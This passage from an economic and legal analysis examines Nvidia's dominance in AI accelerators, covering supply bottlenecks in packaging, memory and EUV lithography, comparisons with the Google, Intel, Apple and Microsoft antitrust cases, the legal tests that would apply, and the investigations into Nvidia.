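This is why CUDA matters less to hyperscalers and the largest AI companies. Google trained its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic used them for Claude. OpenAI has its own language for writing kernels, Triton, although it mostly runs on Nvidia chips. AI may lower smaller buyers' cost of writing kernels too. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the task suits AI because it is easy to check whether a kernel is correct and fast.

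Huang replied that Nvidia's many engineers working inside AI companies often double the speed of a customer's software. He also argued that most of the Nvidia chips in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds serve outside customers. A hyperscaler that can do without CUDA for its own work still has to offer chips its tenants can use. Dwarkesh Patel objected that the biggest tenants are companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can rewrite their software. Both have a point, and how far each is right depends on how much of the cloud business comes from the few largest tenants.

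Small users depend on Nvidia far more than its share of computing capacity suggests. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of the accelerator mentions it tracks in open AI research in 2026. The largest model developers disclose little about their hardware, so the count leans towards universities and smaller companies.

Networking is a separate obstacle, and it probably matters more to the large buyers. Big models run on many chips, so their speed depends on how fast the chips exchange data. Dylan Patel gives rough figures of tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. When running large open models such as DeepSeek at high speed, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as the previous generation, Hopper, although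 its rated arithmetic speed is only two or three times as high and TSMC makes both on the same class of process. Patel attributes most of the difference to networking.

A rival with as many wafers and as much memory as Nvidia could therefore still have a much less useful product. Hyperscalers have the engineers to build their own networks, and Google has done so for years. Smaller buyers generally want a complete system that works when it arrives. Buyers other than hyperscalers accounted for $40 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre sales in the July 2026 quarter.

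### How long the scarcity lasts

Shortages do less harm to competition if they end soon. Huang's claim that no bottleneck outlasts two or three years rested mainly on packaging, and the Epoch AI figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity let us check it:

| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | about 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | about 1.9-fold |
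| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000 to 110,000 | about 1.4-fold |

Huang was right about the speed. Capacity grew about sevenfold in three years, and the first shortage eased in 2025, about two years after it began. But demand can outgrow capacity even when a supplier expands on schedule. Chen reported in September 2026 that CoWoS was in short supply again, five months after Huang had said it was in fairly good shape, and Broadcom still listed packaging among its problems in December.

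Dylan Patel thinks the next limit will be much harder to remove. He calculates how many of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines a gigawatt of Rubin chips requires. The 3-nanometre wafers for a gigawatt each go through an EUV machine about 20 times:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

The other logic wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million passes. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt a year takes about three and a half machines. TSMC and the other chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines. ASML could make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, and a little over 100 a year by 2030.

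The table below extends his figures, assuming that ASML's output rises evenly after 2027 and that demand starts from the 20 gigawatts of new capacity he expected in the United States in 2026.

| Year | EUV machines installed | Gigawatts if AI gets all of them | Gigawatts if AI gets half | Demand if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 99 | 49 | 20 |
| 2027 | 425 | 121 | 61 | 40 |
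| 2028 | 515 | 147 | 74 | 80 |
| 2029 | 610 | 174 | 87 | 160 |
| 2030 | 710 | 203 | 101 | 320 |

If AI gets half the machines and demand doubles every year, lithography becomes the limit in 2028, which is about when Dylan Patel expects it. If demand grows 50% a year instead, it reaches 101 gigawatts in 2030, so the limit would arrive two years later. The table doesn't account for ASML continuing to make the machines faster.

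Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that EUV machines are no exception. He said that if he can convince TSMC of the demand, TSMC will convince ASML, and "once you can build one, you can build ten." He also expects each generation of chips to do much more computing with the same power, so computing capacity could keep growing even if the number of wafers didn't.

Dylan Patel argues that ASML and its suppliers can't expand quickly however much anyone pays. Money isn't the obstacle, since the three and a half ASML machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. ASML depends on more than 10,000 suppliers. One of them is the German company Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand highly specialised people make the mirrors for the machines. He adds that the companies furthest from the AI boom believe in it least,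 so each plans for less demand than its customers do.

Packaging growth isn't enough to settle this, because Dylan Patel agrees that packaging is a much simpler process. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity 2.6-fold in one year, while ASML's yearly output is due to rise by less than half in four years. Memory is a better comparison because it also needs new plants and EUV machines. HBM became the main bottleneck in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain a bottleneck through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026), even though customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. A three-year bottleneck would be at the top of Huang's range.

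We think Dylan Patel has the better argument on lithography. The demand that Huang says suppliers need to see was already clear in 2026, yet ASML planned only modest growth. But Patel's forecast for 2030 depends as much on what ASML chooses to do as on what it can do, and ASML could change its plans. Both men also had a commercial interest, since Huang was selling chips and Patel's firm sells forecasts of shortages.

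For rival designers, the difference mainly affects how far ahead they must plan. If Huang is right, a company that missed its allocation in 2026 can catch up by 2028 or 2029. If Dylan Patel is right, it would have to reserve its 2030 wafers years in advance, before most of its customers had signed contracts. Google and Amazon could take that risk, but a start-up probably couldn't, and neither could AMD without more customers like OpenAI.

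## How the case compares with other digital markets

Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers are secret, but courts and regulators have examined other dominant firms' contracts in detail, sometimes including exact percentages. Google paid phone and browser makers to make its search engine the default. Intel paid computer makers that bought little or nothing from AMD. Apple reserved years of flash memory supply for the iPod. We compare the cases on five questions: who received part of the dominant firm's rent, whether the payment depended on exclusivity, what was scarce, what locked users in, and what ended or weakened the dominance.

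### Google's payments for default search

Most people keep the search engine that comes with their phone or browser. For more than a decade, Google has had contracts with browser developers such as Apple and Mozilla, phone makers such as Samsung, and mobile carriers to be that default. In return, they get a share of the advertising revenue from the searches. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's remedies ruling in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

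Apple's percentage was supposed to stay secret. Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, disclosed it in November 2023, and Google's lead lawyer visibly cringed, as reported by Nylen (2023), in *Google’s lawyer cringes in court when expert reveals confidential revenue figure*. Google gave Apple 36% of its advertising revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. Fortune (2023) gives 2021 as the year of that figure. If the rate was the same in 2022 and covered the whole payment, Google's revenue from Safari searches that year was

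20 ÷ 0.36 = $56 billion

Apple did very little extra work for the 36% of Safari search revenue that Google paid it, so nearly all of that money was rent. If answering the searches and selling the advertisements cost Google 20% of the revenue, the two companies had 80% to divide, and Apple got 45% of it. Nvidia's suppliers together get only 10% to 20% of the rent on accelerators, although they make the product. Google paid heavily to keep Apple from sending its users to another search engine or building one. TSMC could sell its wafers to AMD instead, but it charges every buyer roughly the same price.

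On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolisation. He found that its contracts covered about half of all searches in the United States. A search engine improves by learning from its users' queries, so the contracts also kept rivals from getting the data they needed to catch up, which is the mechanism the shared-profit theory describes.

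Google's payments also discouraged a possible entrant. Apple had the money and the users to launch its own search engine, and its services chief, Eddy Cue, testified that he couldn't disagree with the judge's view that the payments had been a disincentive to doing so. No accelerator supplier is in quite this position, and the companies most like Apple are Nvidia's large customers.

### Why the judge let the payments continue

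Mehta's September 2025 remedy restricts the conditions Google can attach to its payments. Google may not stop a partner from distributing a rival product, tie payment for one of its applications to the placement of another, or make payment depend on keeping an application in place for more than a year. It must also share some search data with competitors. The final judgment came on 5 December 2025 and runs for six years, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025).

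Mehta refused to ban the payments themselves, although he accepted that a ban could open the market. He expected most distributors to keep Google as the default at first even without payment, because their customers prefer it. Google would then get the same searches and save tens of billions of dollars a year. Distributors that switched would earn less, because rivals would bid less if Google couldn't bid. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, testified that it might go out of business. The government's economist predicted that a ban could move up to 31% of searches to competitors, but Mehta found the estimate too speculative. He also relied on a study that modelled Microsoft's Bing as the default in desktop browsers. In that model Google's share fell a lot, but consumers were worse off because many people who prefer Google never changed the setting back.

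The rise of AI chatbots also influenced Mehta. At the 2023 trial, no witness had called them a near-term threat to search engines. By 2025, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could replace some searches, and he hoped these companies could outbid Google if their products were better. But no rival had taken market share from Google by then. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

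Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states followed in February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Google argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best results and earned them the most money (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The states want the appeals court to ban payments for default placement, arguing that Google otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a supporting brief from eight economists, lawyers and technologists. Kimmelman's Harvard Kennedy School paper also criticises Mehta for identifying the payments as the central offence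 and then allowing them. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so a decision is likely in 2027.

Google's argument is partly convincing, since even Judge Mehta expected Apple to keep Google as its default search engine for free at first. That makes it hard to see why Google paid $20 billion a year. Competition from other bidders explains some of the price, and stopping Apple from developing an alternative probably explains some too. We can't tell from the size of the payment how much each contributed.

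The one-year limit on Google's contracts would suit chips poorly. A phone maker invests almost nothing to make Google the default, so it loses little from a short contract. A memory maker about to build a plant needs a much longer one.

### Intel's rebates to computer makers

AMD was Intel's main rival in PC processors. Both made x86 chips, the family that Windows ran on, so a computer maker could switch between them without new software. Intel gave rebates to Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo if they bought all or nearly all of their x86 processors from it, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Between November 2002 and December 2006 it also paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay or cancel particular computers with AMD chips. European competition lawyers call the payments to delay or cancel "naked restrictions", which the law firm Paul, Weiss describes as direct obligations to delay, limit or stop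 selling AMD-based products.

Some computer makers came to depend on Intel's payments. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that these payments had reached 76% of Dell's operating income in one quarter of 2006. Dell paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting the allegations.

The rebates are harder to judge than the naked restrictions because computer makers also paid less for their processors. The problem is that a rival may be able to replace only part of a customer's purchases. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 processors. Intel's list price is $100, with 10% off everything if the computer maker buys at least 95 from Intel. Buying all 100 from Intel then costs $9,000. A computer maker that buys some from AMD loses the rebate on all the others, and AMD has to make up for that in its price:

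| Processors AMD can supply | Cost of the rest from Intel | Highest price AMD can charge for each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5,000 | $80 |
| 30 | $7,000 | $67 |
| 20 | $8,000 | $50 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $0 |

The "as-efficient competitor" test is whether a rival with the same costs as the dominant firm could make a profit at these prices. If a processor costs Intel $60 to make, such a rival could match the rebate if it can supply at least 30 processors, but not if it can supply only 20. The result therefore depends on how much of each customer's demand AMD could have won, which is hard to prove years later.

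The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, lost most of its case on this point. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025), a press release, gives the history:

| Year | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The Commission fines Intel for the rebates and the naked restrictions | €1.06 billion |
| 2014 | The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejects Intel's appeal | €1.06 billion |
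| 2017 | The Court of Justice sends the case back to the General Court | undecided |
| 2022 | The General Court annuls most of the decision, including the findings on rebates | annulled |
| 2023 | The Commission sets a new fine for the naked restrictions alone | €376 million |
| 2024 | The Court of Justice rejects the Commission's appeal against the 2022 ruling | €376 million |
| 2025 | The General Court upholds the 2023 decision but reduces the fine | €237 million |

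The General Court cut the fine to €237 million, 22% of the original amount, because the restrictions affected relatively few computers and some of them were 12 months apart. The penalty for Intel's direct payments to keep AMD products off the market has survived every appeal so far, but the courts overturned the penalty for its much larger rebates because the Commission had not properly assessed their economic effect.

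The same arithmetic would apply to a supplier. Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers, and a vendor pays $20,000 for each, plus a 5% bonus on all of them if it gets at least 95. Selling all 100 to the vendor brings in $2.1 million. If a rival wants 20, the foundry gets $1.6 million for the other 80 and needs $500,000 from the rival to match that, or $25,000 a wafer. If the rival wants only 10, it has to pay $30,000 a wafer. A 5% bonus can therefore raise the price a small rival must pay by 25% to 50%. We know of no such bonus in Nvidia's contracts, but volume terms could have this effect even if they don't mention rivals.

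The European case doesn't seem to have ended Intel's dominance. AMD recovered with a new processor design in 2017 and moved production of its best chips to TSMC in 2019, while Intel's own 10-nanometre process came years late. Nvidia, by contrast, uses the same foundry as its rivals, so a factory problem at TSMC would hurt all of them, and no rival can overtake Nvidia just by using TSMC's better process.

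### Apple's prepayments for flash memory

Apple's flash memory deals are the closest precedent for Nvidia's supply contracts. Apple (2005) announced long-term agreements with Hynix, Intel, Micron, Samsung and Toshiba for NAND flash, the memory that stored music in its smaller iPods. The agreements secured supply through 2010, and Apple planned to prepay $1.25 billion within three months. Samsung, Micron and Hynix (now SK Hynix) are today's HBM makers.

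Flash was in high demand at the time. Reuters quoted an analyst who called it critical for Apple to "tie up capacity". Techpartner.news reported that even before the agreements, analysts had said Apple had booked as much as 40% of Samsung's flash output for the second half of 2005.

Some of the prepayment went to companies adding capacity. On the day of Apple's announcement, Intel (2005) and Micron said they would form a new company to make flash. Apple was to prepay each of them $250 million for a significant part of that company's share of the output, according to PC Perspective (2005). So 40% of the $1.25 billion was linked to new production, which is the strongest argument for such a deal. Apple's claim on Samsung's existing plants was more likely to take memory away from other buyers.

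Smaller makers of music players had complained about Samsung's sales to Apple in the weeks before. Rojas (2005), in *Samsung and Apple being investigated by Korean FTC for unfair trading practices?*, named iRiver and Cowon among the angry companies. A Korean industry group claimed that Apple was getting its memory at 10% to 50% below the market price, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Korea trade group eyeing Samsung/Apple flash deal* (2005). If a player contained $60 of flash at market prices, that discount would have saved Apple $6 to $30.

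South Korea's Fair Trade Commission said it was reviewing the facts but had not opened a full investigation, according to E-Channel News. We know of no penalty that followed. The companies' complaint doesn't fit the shared-profit theory, because Samsung was allegedly charging the dominant firm less. A large buyer can often get a discount just by ordering more, so a low price is weak evidence that Samsung agreed to hurt anyone.

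A lack of flash doesn't seem to have been the main reason rival players did badly in the following years. Prices fell quickly. In September 2006 Apple sold a 4-gigabyte iPod nano for $199, the price of a 2-gigabyte model a year earlier. SanDisk, which made flash in a joint venture with Toshiba, became the second-largest seller of players in the United States in 2006. Microsoft entered the market late that year with the Zune and stopped making it in 2011.

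Apple also had other advantages. It had sold more than 30 million iPods before it announced the flash deals, and for years most songs from its iTunes store played only on Apple's devices. Smartphones, including the iPhone, then replaced dedicated players. The deals may have given Apple a valuable head start in the shortage, and iRiver and Cowon probably lost sales as a result, but we can't tell how many.

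Apple prepaid far more for its size than Nvidia. Apple's $1.25 billion was about a fifth of its revenue in the last quarter of 2005, while Nvidia's prepayments of $3.5 billion in October 2025 were 6% of a quarter's revenue. Nvidia instead relies on promises to buy, which had reached 3.4 times its quarterly revenue by October 2026.

HBM prices could follow the same path as flash prices. Once flash was cheap, Apple's reserved supply gave it little advantage over rivals buying on the open market. If memory becomes plentiful after 2028, Nvidia's contracts could burden it more than its rivals, especially if the contracts fix prices. But Nvidia bought 69% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, while flash also went into phones, cameras and memory cards from many companies. Buyers who missed out on HBM would therefore have fewer alternative sources of supply than flash buyers had.

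### Microsoft's licences and app store commissions

Until 1994, Microsoft offered computer makers contracts that charged a royalty for every machine they shipped with a certain type of processor, whatever operating system the machine ran. Suppose the royalty was $30 and a rival offered its system for $25. Switching to the rival should have saved $5 a machine, but it would have added $25 because the computer maker still owed Microsoft the $30. The contract therefore discouraged computer makers from using rival systems without forbidding it. The Justice Department sued, and Microsoft agreed in July 1994 to stop using these licences. Its dominance on personal computers lasted for decades afterwards, and smartphones did more to weaken it than the end of these licences did.

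Nvidia's take-or-pay contracts could have a weaker effect of this kind. In the earlier example of a slump, the vendor owed $100 for memory whether or not it used it, so making one more accelerator cost it only the $200 for everything else. A rival without such a contract would pay the slump price of $50 for memory, bringing its cost to $250. The vendor could therefore profitably sell at $220, below the rival's cost. However, Nvidia itself would pay for the unused memory, whereas Microsoft's contracts made the computer makers pay.

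Google shares its search revenue with Apple, but app developers receive none of Apple's App Store rent, so they have reason to fight its rules. Gruber (2023) compared the two deals after Murphy's testimony: Apple keeps 30% of app sales and passes 70% to developers, while Google keeps 64% of the Safari revenue and passes 36% to Apple. The game company Epic has fought Apple's rules since 2020. After a court ordered Apple to allow links to payment outside the App Store, Apple charged a 27% commission on those purchases, according to Epic's filings, as summarised by the law firm Steptoe. The US Supreme Court's hearing calendar, *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027*, lists Apple's case against Epic for the first day.

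Whether companies object to a dominant firm depends partly on whether they earn money from its position or pay its markup. Apple and Mozilla earned money from Google's position in search, and Google's lawyers could quote their reasons for choosing it as their default search engine. Buyers of AI accelerators are more like app developers, who pay app store commissions, because they pay Nvidia's markup. The largest buyers have responded by designing their own chips.

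### Where the likeness to accelerators holds and fails

Nvidia resembles these firms in several ways. Its market share is high, switching is hard for most of its customers, and it has reserved a scarce input years ahead, as Apple did. Its suppliers earn more as its business grows. But Google and Intel needed to pay their partners because users could switch easily. AMD's processors ran the same software as Intel's, and anyone can visit another search engine. Nvidia's customers often have to adapt their software and networks before they can switch, so Nvidia has less need to pay anyone for loyalty.

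The best-documented difference from the Google and Intel cases is that nobody has shown that Nvidia pays a supplier on condition that it refuses or limits a rival. Courts that read Google's contracts found payments that depended on default placement, and Intel's payments depended on keeping AMD products off the market. The behaviour of Nvidia's suppliers mostly suggests there is no such condition, since TSMC reportedly turned down Nvidia's request for a dedicated packaging line in 2024 and raised Google's TPU capacity several-fold in 2025. But Apple's 36% share of Google's Safari search revenue became public only through a government lawsuit, so Nvidia's agreements may contain undisclosed conditions.

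Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, where OpenAI will use almost only Nvidia equipment, resembles Google's contracts more than any known arrangement between Nvidia and its suppliers does. The main difference is scale, since the campus is a small part of the market and Google's contracts covered about half of American searches. The two cases would be much more alike if Nvidia made similar deals with most large AI companies.

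Chip suppliers can also add capacity, whereas a browser has only one default search engine, so every default Google wins is one that its rivals lose. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew about sevenfold in three years, so a vendor that reserved all of it in 2023 would have held only a small part of the total by 2026. Reserving capacity therefore shuts out rivals only temporarily, unless the vendor keeps reserving the new plants as well. This argument is weaker for ASML's lithography machines.

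Finally, Nvidia's largest customers are also its rivals. Computer makers in 2002 had no realistic way to make their own x86 processors, and Apple earned more from Google's payments than it expected to earn from its own search engine. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's accelerators but also design their own, and there is no sign that Nvidia pays them to stop. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so customers that make up a large part of Nvidia's market can at least partly replace its chips. Smaller buyers may be in a position closer to that of small computer makers that bought from Intel.

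The earlier cases also took a long time. The final judgment in the Google case came five years after the government sued, and the latest Intel ruling came 19 years after Intel's conduct ended. At that pace, the memory shortage could easily end before a court decided whether anyone had abused it.

| Case | Who received part of the rent | Did payment depend on exclusivity? | What was scarce | What locked users in | What ended or weakened the dominance |
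|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, mobile carriers | Yes, on being the default | Default placement | Habit and better results | Little so far; AI chatbots are the main threat |
| Intel processors | Dell, HP and other computer makers | Yes | Nothing physical | x86 software, which AMD's chips also ran | Intel's manufacturing delays and AMD's better chips |
| Apple's iPod | Flash makers got cash in advance, but no shown share of the rent | None shown | Flash memory, briefly | Songs from iTunes | Smartphones |
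| Microsoft's licences | Computer makers, at most through discounts | No, but they paid for every machine | Nothing physical | Software written for Microsoft's systems | Smartphones, more than the 1994 settlement |
| App stores | No one; developers pay | No payment | Access to phone users | The phone and its apps | Still strong, but under challenge in court |
| Nvidia accelerators | Mostly memory makers, and TSMC to a lesser extent | None shown for suppliers; nearly exclusive at OpenAI's Ohio site | Memory, wafers and packaging | CUDA and networking | Still dominant; the largest customers design their own chips |

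## How competition law applies and which remedies are on offer

A firm may legally earn a 75% gross margin. American law lets a monopolist charge what it can get, and European authorities rarely use their power against excessive prices. A case against Nvidia's supply contracts would therefore have to be about exclusion. In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, and Section 1 covers agreements that restrain trade. The European Union has similar rules in Articles 102 and 101 of the treaty that governs its work. In both places an authority would have to prove roughly four things:

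1. There is a market, meaning a set of products that customers treat as substitutes.
2. Nvidia is dominant in it.
3. The contracts close off a substantial part of the market to rivals.
4. The harm outweighs any efficiencies, such as plants that suppliers would not build without long-term orders.

### Which market, and is Nvidia dominant?

To define a market, authorities ask whether a single firm that controlled a group of products could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If it couldn't, because too many customers would switch to something else, the group is too narrow. Few AI developers would move from accelerators to ordinary processors because of a 5% increase, so the main dispute would be about whether to count custom chips. Counting them lowers Nvidia's share of computing capacity from 88% to 61%.

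In the 1945 Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was too little. Since its AKZO ruling in 1991, the EU's Court of Justice has presumed dominance at a share of 50% or more. With a 61% share, Nvidia would be presumed dominant in a European case, while an American court could decide either way.

A case about supply contracts also needs a market for the input, and the choice matters even more there:

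| Possible market | Nvidia's share of purchases |
|---|---|
| All DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | about 7% |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | 69% |
| All 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, 2025 | 7.4% |
| TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, 2027 (forecast) | more than 70% |
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | 59% |

The DRAM figure again assumes that half of Nvidia's cost of revenue goes to memory makers. This figure is the better guide to whether Nvidia can underpay memory makers, because they can sell ordinary memory to phone companies instead. But AMD can't put phone memory in an accelerator designed for HBM, so the 69% figure is the better guide to whether rivals can be shut out. Nvidia's lawyers would presumably argue for the wider DRAM market.

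### Exclusive dealing and the Tampa Electric test

In 1955 a Florida utility, Tampa Electric, agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one company for 20 years. The coal company then backed out, claiming the contract was an illegal exclusive deal. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 1961. It identified the product and the area in which coal sellers competed, then asked what share of that competition the contract closed off. About 700 producers could have served the area, and the contract covered less than 1% of their coal. The court also gave weight to the utility's need for a steady supply of fuel.

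Later courts have looked for much larger shares. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that a Section 1 claim usually needs a share of 40% to 50%, though a monopolist can break Section 2 with less. European law has no fixed percentage. Since the 2017 Intel ruling, when a firm offers evidence that its conduct could not exclude equally efficient rivals, the Commission has to examine the share covered, the length and terms of the deals, and any plan to exclude those rivals.

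Nvidia's 69% share of HBM looks high enough for either system, but it is only a share of purchases. Suppose the memory makers will produce 100 units in 2028 and Nvidia has contracted for 60. The makers may sell 15 of the 60 to a higher bidder, and another 10 come from a plant they built only because of Nvidia's order. Without that order, total output would be 90, and the contracts keep 35 of those 90 units from rivals:

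35 ÷ 90 = 39%

That is just below the usual American range, although Nvidia's share of purchases is 60%. To do this calculation properly, we would need to know how much of each supplier's output the contracts cover each year, and whether the supplier may sell any of it elsewhere. Nvidia publishes neither. American courts seldom object to exclusive deals of a year or less, but Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

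American law also poses a technical obstacle. The Clayton Act's rule on exclusive dealing, which requires only probable harm to competition, applies to sellers that restrict their buyers. Nvidia is the buyer here, so an authority would have to use the Sherman Act, which sets a heavier burden of proof.

### Bidding up inputs and the Weyerhaeuser test

Ross-Simmons, a red alder sawmill in Washington state, accused a much larger competitor, Weyerhaeuser, of overpaying for logs to drive it out of business. A jury awarded Ross-Simmons $26 million, which the trial court tripled, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award in 2007. It held that such a plaintiff must prove that the bidding raised the buyer's costs so far that the buyer sold its own product at a loss, and that the buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering that loss later by paying less for the input once its rivals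 were gone.

Nvidia is nowhere near selling at a loss. At Morgan Stanley's price of $55,000 for a Rubin accelerator, with roughly $7,300 of parts other than HBM, the 288 gigabytes of HBM would have to cost

(55,000 − 7,300) ÷ 288 = $166 per gigabyte

before Nvidia lost money on the chip, about three times Bernstein's forecast for 2027. Recovering a loss would be difficult too, because memory makers that can sell to phone companies wouldn't accept a low price from Nvidia.

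The test also misses some harmful conduct. In the earlier example from Salop and Scheffman, a dominant firm bought 10 parts that it never used, and its rivals lost a third of their sales. The dominant firm's average cost was 15, including the unused parts, and it sold its product at 40, so a court applying Weyerhaeuser would have dismissed the case. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of gap because a firm that bids more for an input is usually competing for it, and judges can't easily tell competitive bidding from harmful bidding.

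A case against Nvidia on this theory would need evidence that it bought parts without a plan to use them, most likely among its orders for 2029 and 2030.

### Loyalty rebates and bundles

American courts disagree about how to judge rebates. A plaintiff who complains only that a price is too low normally has to prove that it is below cost. For discounts on a bundle of products, the federal appeals court for the western states adopted a different test in *Cascade Health v. PeaceHealth* in 2008. The court subtracts the whole discount from the price of the product that rivals also sell, then compares the result with the seller's cost of making that product. Suppose a customer needs accelerators worth $100 million and network switches worth $10 million, and gets 5% off the accelerators only if it buys the switches too. Subtracting the $5 million discount leaves an effective price of $5 million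 for the switches. If they cost the seller $6 million to make, the bundle fails the test, because a rival switch maker with the same costs could not match the discount without losing money.

In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), the appeals court in Philadelphia treated a set of rebate agreements as exclusive dealing without requiring proof of prices below cost. Eaton, the leading maker of heavy truck transmissions, had signed agreements of at least five years with the four truck manufacturers, offering rebates if they bought between 70% and 97.5% of the transmissions they needed from Eaton. The court ruled this way partly because the truck makers could not do without Eaton's transmissions and feared losing them.

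That reasoning could matter for Nvidia because, during a shortage, Nvidia can reward a loyal customer with more chips rather than a lower price, and a price-cost calculation doesn't account for extra chips. For suppliers, the comparable arrangement would be a bonus like the one in the earlier foundry example, but we don't know whether any of Nvidia's suppliers gets one.

### The investigations of Nvidia

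The public record is thin, especially in the United States, and most of the details come from unnamed sources.

| Inquiry | Began | Latest known status | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department: sales practices and deals | By June 2024 | Open, no lawsuit | Nvidia, which said in 2024 that it had received requests for information |
| US Justice Department: Groq licence | Around the end of 2025 | Open | Press reports only |
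| US Justice Department: Hugging Face purchase | By October 2026 | Asking questions | Press reports only |
| China: conditions on the Mellanox merger | December 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, September 2025 | The Chinese regulator |
| France: Nvidia's conduct | September 2023 | Near its end in July 2026 | The French authority |

Bloomberg made the Justice Department's main investigation public in June 2024. That September, Fortune (2024) carried Bloomberg's report that the department had sent subpoenas and that its San Francisco office was leading the investigation. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena. According to PC Gamer, Bloomberg then reported that the company had received a civil investigative demand about its purchase of the Israeli software firm Run:ai and parts of its chip business. Like a subpoena, such a demand is a formal order for documents, so both accounts can be true.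 Evertiq reports that Nvidia had itself disclosed requests from American and South Korean regulators about its investments and partnerships.

The complaints come mainly from customers and competitors. Data Center Dynamics described claims that Nvidia charged buyers more, or limited their shipments, if they also used AMD or Intel chips. It also described how Microsoft reportedly worried that its GPUs would arrive later if it didn't buy Nvidia's networking cables. Nvidia answered that it "wins on merit". The allegation had become more specific by October 2026, when officials were asking whether Nvidia had offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese report based on Reuters.

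Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The price was $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control an important distribution point for AI and use it against rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not what officials were asking (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*). By 29 October nobody had reported a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and has promised to keep the site open to other chip and cloud companies.

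The Groq inquiry concerns how Nvidia avoided a merger review. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the deal at $17 billion, below the roughly $20 billion in other reports. Companies must notify regulators of large acquisitions before completing them, but a non-exclusive licence and job offers normally don't count as an acquisition. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, thinks fines are possible but a reversal unlikely. The fine for failing to notify was about $53,000 a day in 2025, so a year's delay would cost about $19 million, or 0.1% of the price.

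In November 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the antitrust investigation was continuing, with no sign of criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang (cited in 杨, 2026, *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查*). Huang returned as chief executive later that month, and the US Justice Department had not opened a formal investigation of him before then, according to BFM Bourse's *Nvidia : Aucune enquête formelle du ministère américain sur Jensen Huang*.

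China's case is about promises Nvidia made in 2020, when it bought the networking company Mellanox. The Chinese regulator approved the purchase on seven conditions, two of them secret. It has published no final conclusions since its preliminary finding, according to *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia says the finding concerns its compliance with American export rules, which forced it to sell weaker chips in China. If that is right, the case has little bearing on whether Nvidia excludes rivals.

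The French authority raided Nvidia's offices during an inquiry into cloud computing and later opened a file on the company. In 2024 it published a study that warned about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. Its chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, told reporters on 9 July 2026 that "we are nearing the end of the investigation" but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, 2026). On 4 December the authority co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities on the main inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*, 2026). The European Commission approved the Run:ai purchase without conditions in December 2024, and we know of no formal Commission case against Nvidia's conduct.

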